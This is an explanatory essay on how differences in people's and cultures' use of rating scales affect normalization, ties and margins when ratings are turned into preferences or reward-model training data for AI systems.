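# Normalizing participants' ratings across people and cultures before deriving preferences for AI

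## From a mark on a scale to a preference or a reward

Public consultations about the behavior of AI systems often rely on ratings. A participant reads something an AI model wrote, or a proposed rule for the model, and marks on a scale how good it is or how much she agrees with it. Developers can use these ratings to train a model, and researchers can use them to describe what people in different countries want. But people use scales differently. Some give top ratings freely and others almost never do, and a ten-point gap can mean a lot to one person and very little to another. Researchers therefore often normalize the ratings first, which means adjusting them to try to make them comparable across participants or groups. Subtracting each person's own average is a simple example. Whether a normalization makes a comparison more or less accurate depends largely on how the ratings are used afterwards.

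### The path of one rating

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with language models and rate the replies. Each participant typed an opening message, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer by placing a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it to participants, since seeing the number might have anchored their later ratings.

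Suppose a participant rated one answer 82 and another 64. A researcher can record only that she preferred the first, which gives a pairwise comparison. He can also keep the 82 as a target for a reward model, which developers train on human judgments to score AI responses, or average it with the ratings of everyone else in her country. Kirk and colleagues ranked models by pairwise wins, and in a separate analysis they judged how well a model served a population by its mean rating and by how often participants rated it highest. They chose a slider partly because researchers can convert ratings to rankings but not rankings to ratings. They acknowledged that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

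Before a rating is converted into a preference or a reward, the participant has already converted her opinion into a rating. *Constrained Dual Scaling for Detecting Response Styles in Categorical Data* (Schoonees, van de Velden and Groenen, 2015) splits answering into two steps, in which a person first forms an opinion and then decides how to map it onto the scale. This mapping is called scale use, and only its result reaches the dataset.

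### What the numbers on a scale mean

Three rating formats are common. A Likert item is a statement with ordered verbal answers, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It is named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, and *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable* (2025) dates it to 1932. A numeric scale asks for a number, such as one from 0 to 10. A visual analog scale is a slider between two labeled ends, like the one from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In practice, the formats are sometimes mixed. PRISM's opening survey put agree–disagree statements on a slider, and AI researchers often call any five-point score "Likert", even when there is no statement to agree with.

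Analysts usually code the five answers to a Likert item as 1 to 5. If the scale is ordinal, these codes give only the order of the answers, and nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. If the scale is interval, the steps are equal. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) distinguished the two by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in the scale. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves order; his classic example is the hardness of minerals. An interval scale allows only changes of the form x′ = ax + b, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Any order-preserving change leaves the same case at the median, but it can change which case is at the mean.

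The numbers assigned to rating categories can change which country has the higher mean. In an invented example, three participants in one country all answer 3 on a five-point scale, and three in another answer 2, 3 and 5. The means are 3 and 3.33, so the second country looks more favorable. Recoding the five categories as 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 preserves their order, so on an ordinal reading the new codes are as good as the old ones. But the means become 4 and 3.67, and the first country now looks more favorable. The two countries' medians are equal under either coding.

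Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, demonstrated reversals of this kind, as well as false alarms and missed effects, and found that averaging over several items does not fix them. They also found that in three leading psychology journals, every article that mentioned "Likert" and analyzed ordinal data treated the data as interval. They recommend a model that assumes a continuous judgment behind each answer and thresholds that divide it into categories. The thresholds are estimated from the data and need not be evenly spaced. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tried such a model on simulated ratings of machine-written text. With 50 texts, it detected real differences between systems about as often as the usual interval model did with 100.

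Stevens was less strict than his reputation suggests. He thought that banning means on ordinal data would probably serve no good purpose, because using them often led to fruitful results, but he urged caution about the conclusions. That seems sensible here too, because a normalization that subtracts an average or divides by a spread already assumes the ratings are interval data. Using a slider doesn't remove this assumption, since even spacing on the screen doesn't establish that moving from 50 to 60 reflects the same improvement in the participant's mind as moving from 90 to 100.

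### Habits of answering

A response style is a habit of scale use that persists whatever the question is about. Three are very common. Acquiescent responding is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, extreme responding is a tendency to choose the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding is a tendency to stay in the middle. The table shows how an invented participant with mild opinions would rate four statements about an AI assistant under each habit, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

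| | It should share its own political views | It should stay neutral on politics | It should refuse to help with homework | It should admit when it is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response style | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Acquiescent | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Extreme | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Midpoint | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With the acquiescent habit, she agrees both that the assistant should share its political views and that it should stay neutral. With the extreme habit, she appears to have strong convictions. The midpoint row loses the most information, because it no longer shows even the order of her opinions, and no later arithmetic can recover it. On a slider, she might still have put the statements at 48 and 53, which would have preserved their order. Sliders record finer distinctions than a handful of categories, but *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)*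 cautions that response styles can remain in slider data too.

The same rows could also reflect sincere opinions, since somebody with strong convictions on all four statements would mark 1, 5, 1, 5 too. Schoonees and colleagues describe style and substance as completely confounded in such data, and this confounding causes most of the difficulty with normalization.

*Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles as Opposite Poles* (Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra, 2025) describes how response styles affect summary statistics. Acquiescence can raise the mean on positively worded items and narrow the spread, midpoint responding generally narrows the spread, and extreme responding adds variation unrelated to the topic. The errors are more serious when groups differ in response style. The paper cites a study in which women used the ends of the scale more than men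 did, which produced a spurious link between gender and leadership style. Differences in response style between countries could distort the results of an international consultation in the same way.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, and their average scores ran from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, and another did so in 81%. Yet their rank orderings correlated fairly well with the group's consensus, at 0.71 to 0.87. People can evidently agree on much of an ordering while giving very different scores, though this was a small professional group, so the result isn't direct evidence about differences between cultures.

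### How ratings become rewards

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A developer takes a language model, adds an output layer that produces a single number r for each response, and trains it on pairs in which a person preferred one response to the other. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the standard starting point. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as

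P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which mostly means pushing the reward of the preferred response above the reward of the other. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward leaves each probability unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a reward model trained on comparisons as an absolute measuring device.

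A developer can also skip the comparisons and fit the model to the scores themselves by regression, minimizing the squared error in predicting the 82 or the 64. The level of each rating then matters from the start, along with every rating habit that influenced it.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares scores with directly stated preferences. Annotators scored each response on a five-point scale, then chose the better response in each pair and said how much better it was. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the stated preference. But among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, so comparisons computed from scores don't always match the ones people make. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model scores the better response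 higher, the model fitted to helpfulness scores reached 93.0 and the plain Bradley–Terry model 91.5. Fitting to scores first and then training on comparisons, with more weight on strong preferences, gave 93.7.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the experiment on the same data with a pool of different starting models, and regression did better by a large margin. However, the comparison data left out pairs the annotators could not separate, so the models trained on scores had extra information. I would not use either result to judge absolute scores, because RewardBench checks only orderings, and a model can order responses well even if its reward of 80 means different things for raters in two countries.

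### Two participants and three responses

Ana and Ben each rate the same three responses, P, Q and R, on a slider from 0 to 100.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Ben | 60 | 55 | 50 |

Ana and Ben agree completely on the order, so their ratings produce the same pairwise comparisons: P over Q, P over R, and Q over R. If a reward model is fitted to the scores instead, its best single prediction for P is 75, which is neither Ana's rating nor Ben's. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a workshop paper on this problem, likewise criticizes pooled reward models for fitting an average rater who corresponds to no individual.

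Ben's ratings are each exactly a quarter as far from 50 as Ana's. He may see the responses just as she does but use a narrower part of the scale. In that case, multiplying his distances from 50 by four recovers his opinion and gives Ana's numbers. Or he may use the scale as Ana does but see little difference between the responses, in which case the same multiplication wrongly assigns him a strong preference. Both explanations could also be partly true, and three ratings aren't enough to tell. More ratings would help only up to a point. If Ben rates a hundred responses and never goes above 60, he may be avoiding the top of the scale, or he may not have seen a response he thought was excellent.

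(Authors disagree on whether to count an even compression like Ben's as a response style. Schoonees and colleagues reserve the term for mappings that stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. Raj models each rater with an offset and a slope, which describes Ben's case exactly. Scale use covers both.)

### Four uses of the same ratings

How much the uncertainty about Ben matters depends on the use, and it hardly matters for comparisons within one person. Ben prefers P to Q on either reading, and adding a constant to his ratings or multiplying them by a positive number keeps that order. Raj proved the corresponding result for reward models and checked it on PRISM. Giving each rater a separate offset and slope cut the error in predicted scores by 8.58% relative to one common adjustment, while the share of pairs in the right order stayed at 0.6834.

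When a developer filters responses by absolute reward score, however, the choice of normalization changes which ones are accepted. If the developer accepts only responses that score 70 or more, P and Q pass on Ana's ratings, but none pass on Ben's.

Normalization matters more when comparing country averages. Suppose Ana is typical of her country and Ben of his, so that P averages 90 in one and 60 in the other. The 30-point gap might reflect different opinions about P or different uses of the scale. Giving every participant the same average and spread would make the two countries' averages identical in either case.

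The last use is measuring change over time, as when a deliberative poll surveys people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss a question in small groups. Each participant serves as her own baseline. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* cites research that finds response styles stable over time, and a constant habit of rating ten points too high cancels out when a researcher subtracts the earlier rating from the later one. Subtraction does not correct for a narrow range. If Ben compresses the scale, a change of opinion that moves Ana's rating by 10 points moves his by 2.5. Adjusting each round separately can also erase the change the poll is meant to measure. If discussion leads Ben to rate all three responses ten points higher, and the researcher subtracts his average in each round, his recorded change is zero.

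## What each normalization assumes and what it removes

Most normalizations assume that each participant shifts the scale by a fixed amount and stretches or compresses it by a fixed factor. If that is roughly true, simple arithmetic can undo both, but it also removes any real differences of opinion that take the same form.

### A personal offset and a personal stretch

Write u for a participant's judgment of a response, measured on some scale that all participants share, and r for the rating she gives it. The model is

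r = a + b × u + e.

The offset a is the number of points a participant adds to every rating, and it is negative if she is strict. The stretch b is positive and is the number of points her rating changes when her judgment changes by one point. The noise e covers slips, lapses of attention and anything else that varies from one rating to the next. If Ana's ratings of 90, 70 and 50 are on the shared scale, Ben's ratings of 60, 55 and 50 fit the same judgments exactly, with an offset of 37.5 and a stretch of 0.25.

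In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) estimated how much a and b vary among 3,358 American online workers who used a slider from 0 to 100. They used questions with the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. Relative to the average participant's scale, offsets had a standard deviation of about 8 points for things that the average person would rate near 60. For 95% of people, the stretch was between 0.4 and 1.6. Scale use alone could therefore explain why Ana's ratings are four times as spread out as Ben's only if the two were at opposite ends of that range, which would be rare in a sample like this one.

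The same study gives some support for using a straight line. When Benjamin and colleagues plotted one demographic group's average answers against another's, the points fell close to a line, as they did for individuals who had answered many questions. But only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use carried over from one kind of question to another, so a single offset and stretch per person is an approximation.

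Ordinary ratings can't reveal a, b and u separately, however many of them a researcher collects. For any number c,

a + b × u = (a − b × c) + b × (u + c).

The left side could describe a lenient participant with a low opinion of the responses, and the right side a strict participant with a high opinion, but their ratings are identical. Halving the stretch b and doubling every judgment also leaves the ratings unchanged. To separate scale use from opinion, a researcher needs an assumption from outside the ratings, and normalization is one way to add one.

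### Uneven scales and cut-points

The assumption of a linear relationship can also be wrong. The general model is r = f(u), where f can be any increasing function and each participant has her own. For verbal categories, f is a step function that rises at each cut-point, the threshold between two neighboring categories.

Suppose one participant has cut-points at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a second, who almost never gives a 5, has them at 20, 40, 60 and 95. A response that both judge to be worth 85 gets a 5 from the first participant and a 4 from the second, but a response worth 70 gets a 4 from both. Adding a point to the second participant's ratings would make the two agree on the response worth 85 but disagree on the one worth 70. Moving all the cut-points by the same amount works like an offset, and spacing them more widely works like a smaller stretch, but moving only the top one isn't equivalent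 to either.

*Multi-rubric Models for Ordinal Spatial Data with Application to Online Ratings Data* (2017) estimates separate cut-points for each Yelp user, which improved predictions of their ratings. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) describes a model that compares cultures on a single question by estimating the average and spread of the judgments behind each group's answers. These estimates are only relative, so the researcher must set one group's average to zero, or make the averages sum to zero, and restrict the spreads similarly. If the groups' cut-points differ but the model treats them as shared, the difference will look like a difference of opinion.

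### What cancels when one person compares two responses

Some of these distortions disappear without any adjustment. Suppose a participant rates P and Q, and leave out the noise for now. Then

r(P) − r(Q) = (a + b × u(P)) − (a + b × u(Q)) = b × (u(P) − u(Q)).

Taking the difference removes the offset, whatever its size. The stretch b remains, but because b is positive, P still comes out ahead exactly when she judged it to be better. The margin is b times the margin in her judgments.

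An uneven scale preserves the order of two judgments because f is strictly increasing, so if u(P) is greater than u(Q), then f(u(P)) is greater than f(u(Q)). The margin between them, however, could be almost any size. With verbal categories, two judgments can fall into the same category and tie, but their order can't reverse.

If the straight line holds, one more thing survives, which is the ratio between two margins. Ana's gap between P and Q equals her gap between Q and R, and so does Ben's. Wolfert (2026), in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, treats such ratios as the only numerical information in a preference scale. (He uses z-scores to combine criteria such as cost and functionality, not people.)

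The offset cancels only if it is the same for both ratings, which it won't be if a participant becomes stricter as she goes along. Noise doesn't cancel. If Ben does compress the scale to a quarter, a six-point error is enough to reverse his ordering of P and Q, but not Ana's.

Offsets and stretches don't cancel when ratings from different people are compared. The difference between Ana's rating of P and Ben's includes both people's offsets and stretches, and the difference between two country averages is affected in the same way. Correcting offsets and stretches therefore matters only when a developer uses margins, uses a tie threshold measured in points, or compares one person's ratings with another's.

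### Adjustments that use one person's ratings

Fischer (2004), in *Standardization to Account for Cross-Cultural Response Bias*, classified adjustments by the statistic they use, such as a mean or a standard deviation, and by whether it comes from an individual, a group or a culture. Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, present this scheme as a table of formulas. They report that individual-level adjustment, which psychologists call ipsatization, was the most common in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*. Researchers usually subtract a mean to correct for acquiescence and divide by a standard deviation to correct for extreme responding.

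The table below applies four individual-level adjustments to Ana's and Ben's ratings. Here m is the participant's mean (70 for Ana, 55 for Ben) and s is the participant's standard deviation (20 for Ana, 5 for Ben), calculated by dividing by one less than the number of ratings. Min-max rescaling and ranks also use only one person's ratings, but they fall outside Fischer's scheme because they use neither the mean nor the standard deviation.

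| Adjustment | Formula | Ana: P, Q, R | Ben: P, Q, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | r | 90, 70, 50 | 60, 55, 50 |
| Mean-centering | r − m | 20, 0, −20 | 5, 0, −5 |
| Within-person z-score | (r − m) / s | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Min-max rescaling | (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Within-person rank | position from the top | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Substituting the model into these formulas shows what each one removes. Let ū be the participant's average judgment and s(u) the spread of her judgments. Without noise, her mean rating is a + b × ū, so a centered rating equals b × (u − ū). Centering therefore removes her average judgment along with the offset a. It assumes that all participants like the responses equally well on average. After centering, a participant who thinks most AI responses are poor can't be distinguished from one who is only a strict rater.

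The standard deviation of her ratings is b × s(u), so a z-score equals (u − ū) / s(u). This removes both parts of her scale use, but it also removes the spread of her opinions. It also assumes that everyone sees equally large differences between the responses. Min-max rescaling makes nearly the same assumption, since it treats everyone's favorite as equally good and least favorite as equally bad. It also depends heavily on each person's highest and lowest ratings. If Ana had accidentally given R a 10, her score for Q would have risen from 0.5 to 0.75, although her rating of Q hadn't changed.

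Ranks require the weakest assumption, that each participant's scale is increasing, and are the only adjustment in the table that also removes the effect of an uneven scale. But they discard the distances between ratings, so 90, 89 and 10 become 1, 2 and 3, just as Ana's ratings do.

All four express a rating relative to the other things that the same person rated. Fischer and Milfont illustrate the danger by comparing a mouse with an elephant. Standardizing the lengths of each animal's body parts can make the mouse appear to have the longer tail, which may be true relative to the rest of its body but is false in actual length. The comparison gets worse when participants rate different things. In PRISM, people rated replies to their own messages, so a participant with a high average may have asked easier questions and received better answers. Centering would remove that difference in quality.

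These adjustments also create correlations between ratings. Centered ratings add up to zero for each person, so a higher score for one response requires a lower score for another. If the centered ratings of k responses have equal variance, the average correlation between them is −1/(k − 1). For three responses that is −0.5, even if people's opinions of the three are unrelated.

### The same numbers under different explanations

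If Ben differs from Ana only in using a narrower range of the scale, then z-scores, min-max scores and ranks correctly show no difference between their preferences. Centering corrects too little, because it leaves Ana's margins four times as large as his.

If the other participant really sees less difference between the responses than Ana does, the raw ratings are accurate, and z-scoring makes his 10-point preference for P over R equal to her 40-point one. Centering keeps the 40-point and 10-point margins, but it loses the information that Ana liked the three responses 15 points more on average.

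In a third case, Ben sees small differences and is also strict, so he rates everything 15 points lower than he would if he used the slider as Ana does. Centering is then exactly right, and the raw ratings and the z-scores are both wrong. The six ratings fit all three cases equally well. Benjamin and colleagues object more generally that standardizing each person's answers confounds scale use with real differences in the answers.

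The researcher has to divide by an estimate of each person's stretch or spread, and that estimate is noisy. Even with 18 calibration questions per person, Benjamin and colleagues found that the typical standard error of an individual's stretch was 0.27, while the standard deviation of the estimates across people was 0.38. An estimate near zero would produce a very large adjusted score. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that adjusting individuals' scores was unlikely to be fruitful, and corrected sample averages and correlations instead. Three ordinary ratings are a much weaker basis for an estimate. A participant who marks 51, 50 and 49 with no real preference still gets z-scores of 1, 0 and −1, and one who marks 50 three times has no z-scores because her standard deviation is zero.

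### Adjustments that use a country's ratings

A researcher can instead standardize ratings using the mean and standard deviation from everyone in a country, in one of two ways. What Fischer and Milfont call within-culture standardization replaces each rating r with (r − M) / S, where M and S are the mean and standard deviation of all the country's ratings of all the responses. Within-group standardization uses the same formula but calculates M and S separately for each response.

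Carla, who is from the same country as Ana, rates P, Q and R at 70, 50 and 30. The mean of the two women's six ratings is 60. Subtracting it leaves Ana with 30, 10 and −10 and Carla with 10, −10 and −30. This removes any offset that the whole country shares, along with any real tendency of people there to like AI responses. The 20-point gap between Ana and Carla remains, whether it comes from Ana's generosity or from her opinions. Dividing by S as well would give every country the same spread.

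The country's mean ratings for the three responses are 80, 60 and 40. Subtracting each response's own mean leaves Ana with 10, 10 and 10, and Carla with −10, −10 and −10. Both clearly preferred P to R, but that preference disappears because this method subtracts a different number from each response. With other ratings, it could even reverse a person's order. It also sets every country's average for every response to zero, so it assumes away the differences between countries that an international consultation is meant to find. It is still useful for questions about individuals, such as whether people who rate P above their country's average also rate Q above it.

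Double standardization first standardizes each person's ratings, then standardizes each response across the people in a country. If the researcher only subtracts means, Ana and Carla both have 20, 0 and −20 after the first step and zeros after the second. In general, every person averages zero and every response averages zero in every country, so no differences between country averages remain.

Psychologists have recommended double standardization for finding "culture-free" patterns of correlation, but Fischer and Milfont doubt that it works even for that. They applied only the first step, standardizing within each person, to 150 students' answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire. Three of the five personality factors then no longer matched those in the raw data by the usual criterion.

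A country-level adjustment can correct scale use only to the extent that people in the same country share it. In Benjamin and colleagues' American sample, demographic characteristics explained only 7% of the variance in offsets and 14% in stretches. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) likewise found little connection between respondents' characteristics and how they space neighboring categories, though it leaves cultural background to future work. If countries resemble these demographic groups, a country-level adjustment leaves most individual differences in scale use in place. This is a serious drawback when comparing individuals, but it matters less for a large country's average, where personal offsets tend to cancel out and leave only the shared part.

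### Estimating scale use and opinion together

The methods so far compute a mean or a spread and then treat it as exact. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, estimate scale use and opinions in one model, which takes account of how uncertain each estimate is. Behind every answer they assume a continuous value

y = μ + τ + σ × z.

Here μ is the average for the question, τ is the participant's offset, σ is her stretch, and z is how far her opinion on the question departs from the average. Cut-points that everyone shares turn y into a category. The software version, McCulloch and Rossi's *rscaleUsage*, allows the gaps between cut-points to grow or shrink steadily along the scale. The model is hierarchical, meaning it treats the participants' offsets and stretches as draws from a common distribution, whose shape it estimates from the data.

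The common distribution produces shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate toward the average participant. The pull is strong when she has given few ratings and weak when she has given many. In a simplified version with only offsets, let v be the variance of offsets across people, w the variance of a single rating around a person's usual level, and n the number of her ratings. The best estimate multiplies her observed deviation from the average participant by

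v / (v + w/n).

Suppose that offsets have a standard deviation of 8 points, single ratings have one of 16, and a participant's ratings average 15 points below everyone else's. Shrinkage would estimate her offset at about −6 if she has given three ratings and about −13 if she has given thirty. Ordinary centering would add back the full 15 points in both cases. Shrinkage avoids erratic corrections based on a few ratings mainly by correcting less.

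Rossi's *Analyzing Marketing Data with an R-based Bayesian Approach* applies the model to 1,810 business customers who answered ten questions about an advertising product on a ten-point scale. In the raw data, every question correlated positively with every other, with an average correlation of 0.55, as one would expect if some customers simply give high numbers. After standardization the average was −0.11. This equals −1/(k − 1) for k = 10 questions, a value that standardization more or less guarantees whatever the customers answer. The model estimated an average of 0.16, with clear correlations among the price questions and among some of the effectiveness questions.

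Rossi also compared the scores with customers' spending. The percentage change in spending was 0.69 times the average among the 5% of customers with the highest raw overall ratings, and 3.59 times the average among the top 5% by the model's score. The top 5% is only about 90 customers, though, and the model's advantage over raw ratings was much smaller for the top quarter, at 1.98 against 1.76. Mean-centered scores did slightly worse than raw ones at every cutoff he reported.

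The model still estimates scale use from the same answers it is meant to correct. Benjamin and colleagues object to this, as they do with z-scores, because a customer who is sincerely delighted with everything gives much the same ratings as a lenient one. McCulloch and Rossi warn users not to apply the software to surveys with only a few questions. Shrinkage limits the damage from sparse data but can't supply the missing information. The standard version also has one distribution of offsets for all participants and no term for country. In an international survey, if people in one country really do hold more favorable views on every question, the model can attribute part of that difference to scale use.

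### What scores still tell when scale use is arbitrary

Keeping the rankings and discarding the scores loses some information, even when the shape of people's scales is unknown and rankings seem the cautious choice. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves this while allowing each reviewer any strictly increasing scale, even one that an adversary has chosen to mislead.

In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Rankings don't help because neither reviewer has seen both items. Choosing the item with the higher score is no better in the worst case, where one reviewer always scores above the other, because the choice then depends only on who got which item and is right half the time. Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule can beat a coin toss for every possible pair of scales. Averaging over many reviewers doesn't solve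 the problem either, because each new reviewer may distort scores in a new way.

A randomized rule can do it. The rule picks the item with the higher score with probability (1 + w) / 2, where w grows with the gap between the scores, for instance w = gap / (1 + gap). Suppose the items are worth 0.8 and 0.3, one reviewer reports true values, and a lenient reviewer adds 1. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3. The worse item scores higher, but the gap is only 0.5, so the rule still picks the better item a third of the time. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the rule is right 80% of the time. Averaged over the two cases, the rule is right about 57% of the time.

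This works for any pair of increasing scales because each reviewer would score the better item higher if they rated both. So if one assignment of items to reviewers gives the worse item the higher score, the opposite assignment must give the better item the higher score by a larger gap, which the rule weights more heavily. Wang and Shah extend the idea to rankings of many items, where the scores help order neighboring items that the reviewers' own comparisons leave undecided.

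The gain is small, and the rule can also reduce accuracy. In one simulation with a biased reviewer, the rule was right roughly 55% of the time. When both reviewers reported true values, it was right only about 62% of the time, although choosing the higher score would always have been right. The guarantee also requires scores that agree with each reviewer's ranking, and Wang and Shah note that quick crowdsourced ratings may not do so.

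The need for random assignment is the larger obstacle to comparing countries. A consultation can randomly assign raters to responses, so the result may help it rank the responses, but it can't randomly assign which country's opinions a participant holds. If everyone in one country is lenient, there is no opposite assignment in which strict raters express that country's views, so the result's guarantee doesn't cover the gap between the two countries' scores.

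## Turning scores into comparisons, ties and margins

A developer who wants to train a Bradley–Terry model on ratings must first turn each participant's ratings into pairs. A participant's offset and stretch don't change which of two responses she rated higher. But her scale use can still affect the data through two of the developer's decisions, which are how to treat equal or nearly equal ratings and whether to record how large each difference was.

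### Forming the pairs

The developer pairs up the responses that one participant rated for the same prompt, so n ratings give n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In PRISM, a participant who rated four replies to her opening message provides six pairs, and each later turn, with two replies, provides one more. The developer then subtracts one rating from the other in each pair. The sign of the difference shows which response the participant preferred, and its size is the margin.

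If the two ratings are equal, the developer can drop the pair, keep it as a tie, or pick a winner at random. Kirk and colleagues picked at random during the PRISM conversations to decide which model would continue when two shared the top score. In training data, random picks give each response about half the wins over many ties, so they work like counting each tie as half a win for both responses, but with more noise.

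Any of these choices loses the level of the ratings. Two responses both rated 95 produce the same tie as two both rated 5. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for generated video, adds ties only between good samples. A developer with ratings can do the same, but only if she chooses the ties before discarding the levels.

### Choosing a tie threshold

A difference of one or two points on a slider may just reflect imprecise hand movement, so developers can set a threshold and treat smaller differences as ties.

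An experiment with translations suggests that treating near-ties as clear preferences can harm training. For *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model translate each Chinese sentence 32 times and scored the translations with an automatic metric. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a near-tie, counting the marginally higher one as the winner. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. Training on both kinds of pair gave worse translations than training on the clear pairs alone, at nearly every setting. They also note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses. But all their translation scores came from one metric, so a difference of a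 given size always meant the same thing, which isn't true of ratings from different people.

Suppose a difference must exceed 5 points to count as a preference. Ana's ratings of 90, 70 and 50 differ by 20, 20 and 40, so she provides three decisive comparisons. Ben's ratings of 60, 55 and 50 differ by 5, 5 and 10, so he provides one, P over R. For Ben, Q ties with both P and R, although P beats R. This makes sense if a tie means "too close to call", but not if it means "equally good".

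If a participant's stretch is b and the threshold for a tie is T points on the slider, her judgments of two responses must differ by T/b to avoid a tie. With a threshold of 5 points, Ana, whose stretch is 1, needs a difference of 5. If Ben compresses the scale to a quarter, he needs a difference of 20. A country whose people use a narrow part of the scale would then produce more ties, and a researcher might conclude that they care less about how AI models respond. But if Ben sees little difference between the responses, his ties are accurate.

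A developer could instead set each person's threshold at a fraction of their standard deviation. A quarter of the standard deviation is 5 points for Ana and 1.25 for Ben, which makes all six comparisons decisive. But this is the same as a fixed threshold of 0.25 on z-scores, so it has the same weaknesses. Meaningless ratings of 51, 50 and 49 would also produce three decisive comparisons.

The developer can also base the threshold on repeat noise, estimated by having participants rate some responses twice. If a person's repeated ratings of one response have a standard deviation of s, noise alone will produce differences larger than about 2.8 × s only 5% of the time. If Ben's s were 1.5, his threshold would be about 4 points and all three of his comparisons would count. If his s were 5, the threshold would be about 14 points and none of them would count.

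This threshold adapts to scale use in a more defensible way. If the noise comes from Ben's judgment, compressing the scale shrinks the noise along with the differences between his ratings, and the threshold shrinks too. If the noise comes from placing the slider, it doesn't shrink, but then his small differences are less reliable. The threshold indicates only whether Ben would probably give the same order again, not how much he cares. Estimating s well for one person also takes many repeat ratings, and people who remember their first rating will look more consistent than they are.

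### Discarding, splitting or modeling ties

Discarding ties loses the information that two responses were close, and can also remove evidence about what doesn't matter to people. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds selected pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant features, so that models rely less on those features.

Counting a tie as half a win for each response records that the two were close, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from disagreement. This is a serious problem in a consultation on a controversial question, because two participants who see no difference between A and B produce the same total as two who hold strong and opposite preferences.

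A model of ties keeps the two cases apart, but it has to assume something about how ties arise. Let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B. Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that a judge can't notice a difference below some threshold and declares a tie instead. Their model is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(−d))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) / [(1 + θ × exp(−d)) × (1 + θ × exp(d))].

The threshold is the logarithm of θ. When θ is 1 there are no ties, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Davidson (1970) started from the requirement that the possibility of a tie should not change the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of those two chances, which gives

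P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν × exp(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν × exp(−d/2) / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν × exp(−d/2)).

When ν is 0, there are no ties. Chen and colleagues set θ to 3 and ν to 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time under either model.

The choice between the models affects what a reward model learns when a developer discards ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Davidson's model separates whether there is a tie from who wins otherwise, while Rao and Kupper's does not. Each entry in the table is the reward difference that the reward model would learn from unlimited data if the true difference were 1.

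| Treatment of ties | If ties follow Rao and Kupper (θ = 3) | If ties follow Davidson (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Count half a win each | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Fit the correct tie model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Discarding ties wastes data but doesn't distort the reward under Davidson's model, while under Rao and Kupper's it exaggerates the difference in reward. Counting each tie as half a win for each side shrinks the difference under both models. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proved this shrinkage for Rao and Kupper's model and showed that it never exceeds log((1 + θ²) / (2θ)), or about 0.51 when θ is 3.

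Ties that a developer creates with a threshold on ratings resemble those in Rao and Kupper's model, since both arise when a noisy difference is too small. For ties created this way, the appropriate θ depends on each person's stretch. Using a single θ for all participants, as Chen, Liu and their colleagues do, therefore has the same problem as using a fixed threshold.

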